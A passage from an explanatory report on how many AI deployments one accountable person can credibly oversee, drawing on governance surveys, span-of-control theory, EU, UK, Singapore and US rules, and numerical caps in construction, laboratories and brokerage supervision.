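# How many AI deployments one accountable person can oversee

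## What it means to name one person for many AI deployments

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often keep a register that lists their systems and the owner of each. Each entry describes a deployment, which is one AI system used for one purpose, such as answering customers' questions. The owner, or accountable person, is the named individual who must answer for that deployment and has the authority to change or stop it. The oversight span is the number of deployments for which one person is accountable at the same time.

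Suppose a firm has 40 AI deployments, including a customer chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants, and an agent (an AI system that takes actions itself) that pays suppliers. The firm's register lists the chief operating officer as the owner of all 40. Although the register is accurate, an auditor could not tell from it whether she has ever looked at the applicant-ranking tool, or whether she could switch it off on a Friday evening without asking another department.

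Surveys leave similar doubt about who is accountable for each deployment. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, covered accountability in their third AI survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework. But most firms also reported three or more accountable persons or bodies, and naming someone for the whole framework does not assign a person to each deployment. A wider poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 people who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm at their organisation. Twenty-eight per cent named the board or executives,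 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. These are employees' beliefs, so the 20% does not show how many organisations lack an owner. However, an owner is of limited use in an incident if audit and security staff cannot identify them.

### Four roles behind one name

The chief operating officer's name could stand for any of four jobs, and each runs out of room in a different way.

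Being accountable for a deployment takes almost no time while the system works as intended. One person can be named for many deployments, but in practice the limit is how many she knows well enough to explain and correct when something goes wrong. The law may also impose other duties.

Launch approval requires sign-off, meaning a recorded approval by a named person. Launches come unevenly. One executive could carefully review forty launches spread over four years, which is ten a year. If all forty came in a single quarter, the executive would have to review about three a week, but the register would look the same afterwards.

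An overseer reviews or intervenes in the work of a live deployment, and may or may not be the accountable person. The overseer's attention in a given hour limits how many deployments they can watch, so ten quiet deployments may be easier to watch than two troublesome ones.

The workload of approving individual decisions hardly depends on the number of deployments. If one claims-handling system sends 300 decisions a day for approval and each takes two minutes to read properly, the approver has ten hours of work a day from one deployment.

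In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says that an executive who approves an agent's role is accountable for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is accountable only for the decision they can actually make. If a firm names one person for both responsibilities, it may treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

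Firms seem to do some of these jobs much better than others. The regulators repeated their survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most firms reported formal accountability structures. Human approval and pre-launch review were common, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less so. A name in such a firm's register is therefore better evidence that somebody approved the launch than that anybody is monitoring the deployment now. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports the FCA's finding that some firms deployed AI tools before settling who governed them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them to a human who must respond.

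The mix of roles also varies between organisations. In the ISACA poll, 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% that humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% that humans step in only when alerted. Another 20% did not know. Overseeing 40 deployments would involve a very different amount of work under each of these arrangements.

### What counts as one deployment

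The number 40 also depends on how the firm counts deployments. If a company runs 500 copies of one customer-service agent, all with the same instructions, permissions and kind of customer, a fault in one is probably a fault in all, and one correction fixes them all. Another company might run ten agents that do different jobs, such as screening job applicants, paying invoices and drafting replies to regulators. Each has its own permissions and can harm different people, and knowing the invoice agent well is little help in judging the screening agent.

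If we count running copies, the first company has 500 systems and the second has ten. If we count deployments by purpose, permissions and affected people, the first has one and the second still has ten. Counting by supplier could give a total of one for each company, if each bought everything on a single platform. A manager can therefore count copies to argue for more staff, or platforms to reassure an auditor, without any change in the work.

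When measuring an oversight span, it is better to count deployments by purpose, permissions and affected people, because these determine what the accountable person has to understand. However, this count hides volume. If 500 copies count as one deployment and each refers two cases a day to a human, people have to handle 1,000 cases a day, but the register shows only "1". The register therefore also needs to show each deployment's volume.

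Some cases are hard to classify. ITPro describes an invoice agent that settles small discrepancies alone and sends unusual cases to a person. Changes to a supplier's bank details go through a separate check outside the agent's control. This is reasonably one deployment with several levels of authority. If the firm gave bank-detail changes to a second agent with its own permissions, it would have two deployments. One of the 500 customer-service copies becomes a new deployment once the company lets it issue refunds or assigns it to customers in debt.

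Few organisations seem to have settled such questions. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which different teams in the same organisation described AI agents inconsistently. Forty-three per cent of respondents said their organisation runs agents through shared or generic accounts, 36% said it gives an agent its own identity, and 31% said it lets agents operate under a human user's identity. Organisations often use several of these methods at once. Ten agents on one shared account look like a single user in an access log. The British regulators also changed their unit. Lewis Silkin describes the 2024 results in terms of AI "use cases" and the 2026 results in terms of "AI systems". Anyone comparing two firms' spans, or one firm's span over time, needs to know first what each number counts.

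### Where the idea of a limited span comes from

Long before AI, armies and businesses worried about the span of control, the number of subordinates who report directly to one supervisor. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, argued in 1921 that most people work best with three to six subordinates. He thought two capable branch heads would leave a manager underemployed, and six would fill a ten-hour day. He told of a politician at the Ministry of Munitions who gave seventeen subordinates direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork. He added that one person can manage more subordinates when each carries less responsibility, a qualification that bears on AI registers.

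V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to put this on a mathematical footing. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, dates the paper to March 1933, and Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937), in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, reprinted it. Graicunas thought that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only their direct relationship with each subordinate. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he also has to reckon with how Dick behaves when Harry is in the room, and with what the two think of each other. For n subordinates Graicunas counted:

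- n direct relationships, one with each subordinate;
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, since each subordinate has a view of every other;
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, one for each subordinate in every possible group of two or more.

For n subordinates, the sum is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1). With four subordinates this gives 4 × (8 + 3) = 44, made up of 4 direct, 12 cross and 28 group relationships. With five it gives 5 × (16 + 4) = 100. Because the fifth subordinate more than doubles the total, Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and most probably only four.

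The arithmetic is correct, but it does not support the limit. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are the figures for four subordinates, so he had already assumed the answer. He also had no way to weigh one kind of relationship against another, so two colleagues who quarrel daily add as much to the total as two who have never met. When he counted each pair and group only once, his totals for four and five subordinates fell to 21 and 41, but he preferred the larger figures as the safer standard.

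The formula counts possible relationships, without measuring how many hours they take or how often they need attention. For the firm with 40 deployments it gives about 22 trillion, a figure the chief operating officer cannot use to estimate her weekly workload. Graicunas made an exception for routine work and for subordinates whose work is unconnected. His example was a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates, three of them in charge of similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

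That exception is probably the most useful part of the paper for AI. A chatbot and an invoice agent that share no data, staff or customers add two items to their owner's load but no meaningful cross relationship. But if the applicant-ranking tool feeds an agent that books interviews, a fault in the ranking affects the bookings, so the owner has to understand how the two work together.

Later writers were less attached to a fixed number. Herbert Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* criticizes four accepted principles of administration, including a small span of control. In *Defining the Span of Control*, Ouchi and Dowling (1974) complained that scholars had used the term so loosely that it no longer communicated much, and proposed keeping it as a measure of how closely superiors and subordinates are in contact. RAND's *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"* treats the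 supervisor as the service point in a waiting line, so what matters is how much demand the workers place on the supervisor. This seems the better approach for AI, because whether 40 deployments are too many depends on how much attention each one needs.

Emergency management did keep a recommended number of people per supervisor. FEMA's *ICS Principle*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives a range of three to seven, based on experience. Fewer than three tends to be inefficient, and more than seven is generally too many. The 2017 edition of the National Incident Management System, the federal government's doctrine for running emergencies, is less strict. According to the text quoted in EMSI's *Summary of Changes to 2017 NIMS*, one supervisor to five subordinates is optimal but only a guideline, and effective management often needs a significantly different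 ratio. FEMA's *NIMS Management* has the same wording and keeps the range of three to seven in a diagram caption. According to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, supervisors who can no longer manage everyone assigned to them can appoint subordinate supervisors or move people elsewhere.

The guideline comes from situations where every subordinate may need direction within the same few hours. Most AI deployments do not need that on most days, so the guideline does not show that 40 is too many. It is more relevant on days when several of the 40 fail together.

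### Three conditions for credible oversight

No number carries over directly, so it is better to ask what the chief operating officer needs to oversee a single deployment. She needs time to look at it, the competence and information to judge what she sees, and the authority to change or stop the system if she is not satisfied. If she lacks any of these for a given deployment, naming her as the accountable person for it is not credible, even if the register lists only a few deployments.

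These conditions adapt a stricter list from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains causal power as the ability to influence the system in relevant ways, and epistemic access as enough knowledge of the system, its state and the likely effects of intervening. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, and fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Causal power corresponds to authority, and epistemic access to competence and information. A person needs time to exercise any of these, and time is the condition that an extra deployment most directly reduces. Good intentions also matter, but they presumably don't change when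 an executive goes from five deployments to 40. Sterz and colleagues add that different settings call for different levels of knowledge and power, so the owner of a spelling checker needs less of both than the owner of an applicant-ranking tool.

Adding deployments to the register affects each condition differently. The named person's time is split among them, so a 40-hour week spread over 40 deployments leaves an hour for each and nothing for the rest of the job. Knowledge depends more on how varied the systems are and who built them. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms in the 2026 survey relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed internally, against 24% for systems from third parties. Third parties supplied 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those with high materiality, meaning those that matter most to the firm. The named person may therefore be relying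 largely on what the supplier tells them about many of the highest-stakes systems.

Authority need not shrink as deployments multiply, but it is often incomplete from the start. In an IBM (2026) study of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they answer for AI systems they do not fully control. IBM sells AI governance products and has an interest in this finding, though other evidence supports it. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* describes a later IBM study that included 100 senior AI leaders in the UK, only 16% of whom had full authority over AI investment. Control of a budget is not the same as power to stop a system, but the study also reported a worldwide result closer to that power. The leaders who got the best results from AI were almost four times as likely as the others to be able to adjust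 or pause a running system without major disruption.

A lack of authority may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. The finding does not show how well they would have overseen the drone, but it suggests that an organisation cannot make someone feel answerable just by naming them.

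Even full authority is of little use if nobody knows how to exercise it. In the ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed it could do so within an hour. A later ISACA release reported that only 12% said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly.

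## What the law requires of the named person

The law partly determines whether the chief operating officer can be the owner of all 40 deployments. Some laws require the organisation to find capable overseers, some make a named manager personally answerable, and the requirements of others depend on whether a human took a real part in each decision. A bank with offices in London and Frankfurt that uses the applicant-ranking tool may have to satisfy the European Union's AI Act, two versions of data protection law and British financial regulation.

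### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Its use may also be listed in Annex III of the Act, which according to National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Of the 40 deployments, the applicant-ranking tool is therefore probably high-risk, while the customer chatbot and the invoice agent probably are not.

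Article 14 applies to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
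- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page takes in the amendments of July 2026 and marks no change to these requirements.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a matching duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (full text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page). The article explicitly requires two of the three conditions for credible oversight, competence and authority. It does not explicitly require the third, time, although "support" can reasonably include it, since a trained overseer with no free hours cannot monitor anything.

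Both articles concern overseers, and neither requires a deployer to name one accountable person for each system, so listing the chief operating officer in the register does not by itself satisfy Article 26(2). The firm has to show who oversees the ranking tool, what training they have had and whether they can stop it. If the firm has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

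Some firms also have the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) mentions a firm creating an agent to sift CVs, or putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system. Such a firm may have to build the means of oversight into the system itself.

The Act sets no maximum number of systems per overseer, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. However, the provider's instructions could make a number binding. Article 14(3) allows the provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take steps to follow the instructions for use. If the supplier of the ranking tool specified one trained reviewer for every 200 applications a day, the firm would have to staff for that. This conclusion comes from reading the two articles together, and no court seems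 to have ruled on it, but an auditor should check the instructions before concluding that no limit applies.

#### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where one would expect heavy use of such systems, are exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

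This is a minimum number of people for each decision, so it doesn't directly limit how many systems one person may oversee, but it does affect workload. If a system produces 100 matches a day and each check takes three minutes, two separate checks of every match take ten hours of staff time.

#### What the Act counts as one system

Under the draft guidelines, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, several AI systems that together influence an individual decision are classified as one system, as are linked agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. If the applicant-ranking tool feeds an agent that decides whom to interview, the two may legally be one high-risk system even if the firm's register lists them separately. Putting a human in the process does not remove the high-risk label either.

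#### Dates and missing guidance

These duties do not yet apply. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Under the draft guidelines, systems already in use before their cut-off date are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm with many older systems may therefore have different deadlines for different high-risk entries in its register.

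There is little official advice on oversight. The European Commission's May 2026 draft covers only classification and leaves the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reproduces the Commission's plan to develop guidelines on both during 2026.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a non-binding guide to Article 14 while the European technical standard on oversight was still in development. The guide distinguishes human-in-the-loop oversight, where a person validates each action before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop oversight, where a person can reverse actions afterwards. AESIA concedes that validating every action is often impossible at high volume, but usually recommends it for high-risk uses because harm to someone's rights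 may be hard to undo. In one example, a system proposes how much aid each family should receive and a public official checks the proposals one by one.

Under this advice, the number of overseers would depend on the number of decisions. An agency with 50 aid applications a day might need one official, and an agency with 5,000 would need a large department, even though each has one deployment. The guide gives no figure for how many proposals one official can check.

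It is also unclear what evidence of compliance a regulator will accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works, and treats both as possible future tests of compliance with Article 14. A checklist could confirm that the overseer of the ranking tool attended a course, but not whether she notices a bad ranking, which only an experiment could show.

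Agents make these requirements harder to meet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes a system's limits and risks stay fairly stable after launch, and that its oversight duties fit poorly with systems meant to run largely without humans. If they are right, an overseer who has every ability on the Article 14 list at launch could lose some of them as the agent takes on new tasks.

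#### A separate code for model developers

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, can follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses its rules on who manages that risk. A developer that follows the code must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. It must also give the people who hold them appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information.

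The code does not cover a company that only uses a chatbot, but an auditor could still borrow its list of resources, which is more concrete than the "necessary support" of Article 26(2). For each of the 40 deployments, the auditor could ask what staff, budget and information the chief operating officer has.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusal of a loan. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

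Much therefore depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every output takes part only formally. In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

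The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in Article 22 of the GDPR in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank could not explain the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply to the ranking tool's output if the recruiter nearly always follows it.

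Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this claim, but two years later, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because it had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge. In a parallel case, the appeal court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

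Neither court set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, but both rulings make a large caseload risky. The claims approver has 300 decisions a day, and each takes two minutes to read properly. If she has five hours for the work, she can give each claim only one minute. Her employer would then struggle to show that she considers all the relevant data, and the decisions might count as solely automated even though her name is on every one.

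The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, mainly to clarify when a contract makes automated decisions permissible. Britain has already replaced its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, but keeps stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest a significant decision, so somebody has to be available to respond.

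In AI guidance written under the old Article 22, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, said that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This guidance also fits the new wording well. A firm that wants to rely on its approver therefore needs records of how often she disagrees with the system and why.

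### British financial regulation

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime comes closest of all these laws to the idea of an accountable person. It covers banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms in the UK. The regulators must approve each senior manager, and each manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they answer for.

The regime has no separate role for AI. In its *AI Update* of 2024, the FCA linked technology to the Chief Operations function, and overall risk management to the Chief Risk function, at firms that have those functions. If our chief operating officer worked at a large bank, the regulators might therefore expect her to be named as responsible for all 40 deployments, and the number alone would not breach the regime.

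Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, regulators can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in an area she was responsible for and she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The regulator has to prove this. Under its guidance on the duty, the FCA considers whether the manager stayed adequately informed about the business and whether she let it expand without reasonably assessing the risks. Growth from five deployments to 40 is an expansion of that sort, so she would be in a better position if she had recorded, before accepting the later ones, how she would keep track of them.

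Certification applies to less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm. Their firm, rather than the regulators, must certify at least once a year that each of them is fit and proper. One certified role covers staff who approve the launch of a trading algorithm or a material change to one, or who monitor whether its use complies with the rules. Financial regulation rarely sets personal requirements for the people who sign off software. The requirements for this role do not cap the number of algorithms one person can oversee, and they do not cover AI unrelated to trading. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirements from legislation so that the regulators could replace them with more flexible rules, so these requirements may have changed.

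### Singapore's guidelines for finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. According to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* in The Business Times, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability, but it does not require a dedicated AI committee.

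The inventory that each institution must keep is more useful for measuring how many systems one person oversees. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the inventory should list each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. An auditor could then count how many systems are listed under each name. Institutions must have the inventory ready by October 2027, and have another year to meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control.

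Such an inventory shows who is legally responsible for each agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can't establish this, though they can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act. They are proposing their own legal registry for agents, so they have reason to stress this gap, but many firms use shared accounts for agents, which suggests that the gap is real.

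MAS also wants controls to match the risk. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much closer scrutiny. The institution remains accountable for third-party AI in the services it delivers.

Agents have a separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which MAS published in July 2026. Rahmat Lim &amp; Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes it as an industry-developed proposal for how institutions authorise an agent's actions, when they bring in a human and what they record at each decision. Institutions apply the checks before the agent acts. For example, an institution could let a payment agent settle small invoices alone but hold a large transfer to a new recipient for a human to review.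 Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful.

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, publishes the cross-sector *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework states that humans must remain accountable, but that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. It has less force than the MAS guidelines. In a parliamentary question published by the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), the MP Sylvia Lim called it a voluntary code.

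This is hard to reconcile with the Spanish advice to validate every high-risk action. AESIA was writing about high-risk systems and IMDA about agents in general, but a bank that uses agents for credit decisions would have reason to follow both. Cost helps explain why firms would rather have humans review selected decisions. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running the agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's processing. These figures come from one kind of workflow, and MongoDB sells to companies that build agents.

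### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires the head of each US government agency to designate a Chief AI Officer. This officer promotes the use of AI and coordinates how the agency manages the risks of AI.

The stricter requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for these uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, and suitable human oversight and accountability. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless it gets a waiver.

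The memorandum requires a named official for two decisions. The first is to waive a minimum practice for a particular use, which the Chief AI Officer can do in coordination with other officials and must justify in writing. The second is to accept the risk, which an official must do on record in the impact assessment. The memorandum does not appear to reserve the second decision for the Chief AI Officer, so an agency could divide this work among officials who know each programme or give it all to one person. The memorandum sets no limit on how many systems one official may accept risk for.

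### Whether any of these rules sets a span

None of the rules described above caps the number of AI systems one person may oversee or answer for. The two-person check for biometric matches is the closest, but it sets a minimum number of people per decision. A provider's instructions could impose a limit in a particular case, and sector rules elsewhere may contain one. On this evidence, AI law generally requires adequate oversight and leaves the organisation to work out how much one person can handle.

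A fixed cap of ten deployments per person would be needlessly strict for spelling checkers and much too generous for systems that rank job applicants, so it makes sense that Article 14 ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and that MAS ties controls to risk. But without a cap, a firm can keep adding deployments to one person's list without crossing any clear line, and may find out that the list was too long only after something has gone wrong. Legislators and regulators in some other fields have chosen a numerical limit, among them FINRA, which supervises American brokers.

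| Rule | Named role | What the person must be able to do | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers of a high-risk system | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop it | No cap on systems; at least two people must confirm each remote biometric match, with exemptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | Oversee with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | None, unless the provider's instructions contain one |
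| GDPR, Article 22 | Human reviewer of a significant decision | Consider the relevant data and change the decision | None |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human with meaningful involvement in a significant decision | Influence the decision; intervene when the affected person asks | None |
| UK senior managers regime | Senior manager whom the regulators approve | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | None |
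| UK certification regime | Staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms | Meet the firm's yearly test of fitness | None |
| Singapore's MAS guidelines | Board, senior managers and the accountable humans in the inventory | Oversee AI risks, with controls in proportion to the risk | None reported |
| US Memorandum M-25-21 | Chief AI Officer; official who accepts the risk | Waive a minimum practice in writing; accept the risk of a high-impact use | None |

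## Legal caps on how many things one person may answer for

Legislators and regulators have been more willing to set numerical limits outside AI. In New York City, a construction superintendent may be the primary superintendent for only one job. An American medical laboratory director may direct at most five laboratories, and an American brokerage normally needs a separate on-site supervisor for each supervisory office. The chief operating officer's 40 deployments would far exceed any of these limits. Whether a similar limit would make sense for her depends on where these numbers came from and how well they have worked.

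The rules limit how many things one person may answer for in different ways. A fixed cap sets a number that no one may exceed. A presumption sets a normal number, which an organisation may exceed if it records good reasons. A visit requirement sets no number, but it limits how many places one person can cover because visits take time.

### New York's one-job rule

A construction superintendent is the licensed person a builder names to keep a site safe and make sure the work follows the approved plans. Most new buildings, full demolitions and large alterations need one. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the New York city building code* (2021) lowered the maximum number of primary jobs per superintendent from ten to five in June 2022, then to three in January 2024 and one in January 2026. Anyone in charge of a major building, which in 2022 meant ten storeys or more, already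 had to give up all other primary jobs.

The same law also bars anyone from taking more jobs than they can adequately perform, so a superintendent with three jobs in 2025 could have been within the cap and still have broken the law.

The city enforces the limit through building permits. After the New York City Department of Buildings' *Local Law 149 of 2021* (2023), the department refused permits to anyone whose superintendent was already on three active ones. It took longer to enforce the one-job limit this way. Since 13 July 2026, under the department's *Follow-up 1 for Local Law 149 of 2021* (2026), the online permit system has refused a new permit if the superintendent is already named on an active one, so no inspector has to notice the problem.

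The New York City Department of Buildings' *New Construction Superintendent Limitations Begin January 1, 2026* (2025) sets out several exceptions:

- Superintendents who held two or three smaller jobs at the end of 2025 may carry on with them, but may not replace a job that finishes, and must be down to one by 1 January 2027.
- With the department's approval, one superintendent may cover several smaller jobs on the same lot or on contiguous lots.
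- A superintendent may still serve as a backup on somebody else's site. The law allows this only while no work at their own site requires them.

Superintendents' duties are changing along with the cap. They used to have to visit each site every day that work was under way, and leave a "competent person" in charge when they were elsewhere. From January 2027 they must be on site whenever work is going on, apart from low-risk activities such as painting, and only another superintendent can stand in for them. Because the law will require constant presence, each superintendent can be responsible for only one site.

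Less evidence supports the earlier steps. La Rocca (2021), in *Testimony Before the New York City Council Committee on Housing and Buildings*, supported the change as the city's buildings commissioner and pointed to 75 construction deaths since 2015. She did not compare superintendents who had few jobs with those who had many, so her testimony is no evidence that three jobs are safe and five are not. Injuries fell from 761 in 2018 to 502 in 2020, before the cap came down, though the pandemic had also halted much construction.

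The department reasoned that the responsible person would be on site more often and could catch dangers before an accident, as reported in The Real Deal's *New rules could squeeze supply of construction superintendents* (2022). This is plausible, and the cap at least targets the right buildings. According to ENR's *Jobsite Fatalities*, most building construction deaths in the city occur on smaller projects, which are the ones where a superintendent could still oversee several projects at once.

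Results since then are hard to interpret. The department counted 692 injuries in 2023, 482 in 2024 and 320 in 2025, according to El Diario NY's *NYC refuerza la seguridad en obras de construcción tras muertes y tarjetas* (2026). The first drop coincided with the move to three jobs, but the second came while the cap stayed the same, and the city was also doing a growing share of its inspections without waiting for complaints. Deaths rose from seven in 2024 to ten in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, under the one-job rule, deaths fell to four from eight a year earlier, while injuries rose to 232 from 225. These numbers are small, and some superintendents are still finishing their older jobs. The injury count may also be incomplete, since journalists found nine injured workers missing from the department's records.

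The cap also raises staffing needs and costs. The Real Deal reports that superintendents averaged three jobs in spring 2022 and that 360 of them had more than five, so the old ceiling of ten probably restrained very few people. That August the city had 3,908 active superintendents and 2,632 sites that needed one, which on paper was enough for each site to have its own. But if the average was still three, fewer than 900 people were covering all those sites, and a one-job rule would require about three times as many. An affordable-housing association put the cost of full-time superintendents and safety staff at $500,000 for a two-year project of seven to nine storeys. A strict cap on AI deployments would likewise require more people qualified to own one.

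### Five laboratories and two visits a year

eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, the federal rule for American laboratories that carry out high-complexity tests, lets one person direct at most five laboratories and requires the director to visit them. The director answers for staff competence, accurate results and the correction of any problems. Directors may delegate much of this work to qualified colleagues, but they remain responsible for it and must set out in writing what each person may do.

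The director must also visit each laboratory at least once every six months and be available by phone or online in between. The two visits required each year must be at least four months apart. The laboratory must keep a record of each visit, with evidence that the director performed some of a director's duties there.

The limit of five dates from 1992. The government added the visits in a revision published in December 2023, and they provide some proof that the director has been to each laboratory. The time they take does not explain the limit, because five laboratories require only ten visits a year, and a director who spent one day a week on visits could see 25 laboratories twice a year. The regulation gives no other reason for choosing five, and it counts a laboratory that runs a few dozen tests a day the same as one that runs thousands.

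### One supervisor per office, unless the firm can justify more

FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), takes a more flexible approach in *3110. Supervision*. The rule concerns offices of supervisory jurisdiction, which do important work such as executing orders, approving new accounts or supervising other branches. Each must have a principal, a registered supervisor with the authority to do the job, who is physically present on a regular and routine basis. Part 3110.03 therefore presumes that one principal will not cover more than one such office.

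A firm may depart from this if it decides that it is necessary, but it must first consider, among other things:

- whether the principal has the experience and training to supervise the people and activities in each office;
- whether the principal has the capacity and time;
- whether the principal also sells to customers;
- whether the offices are close enough together for regular visits;
- what each office does, including its size, the complexity of its products, its volume of business and any history of misconduct.

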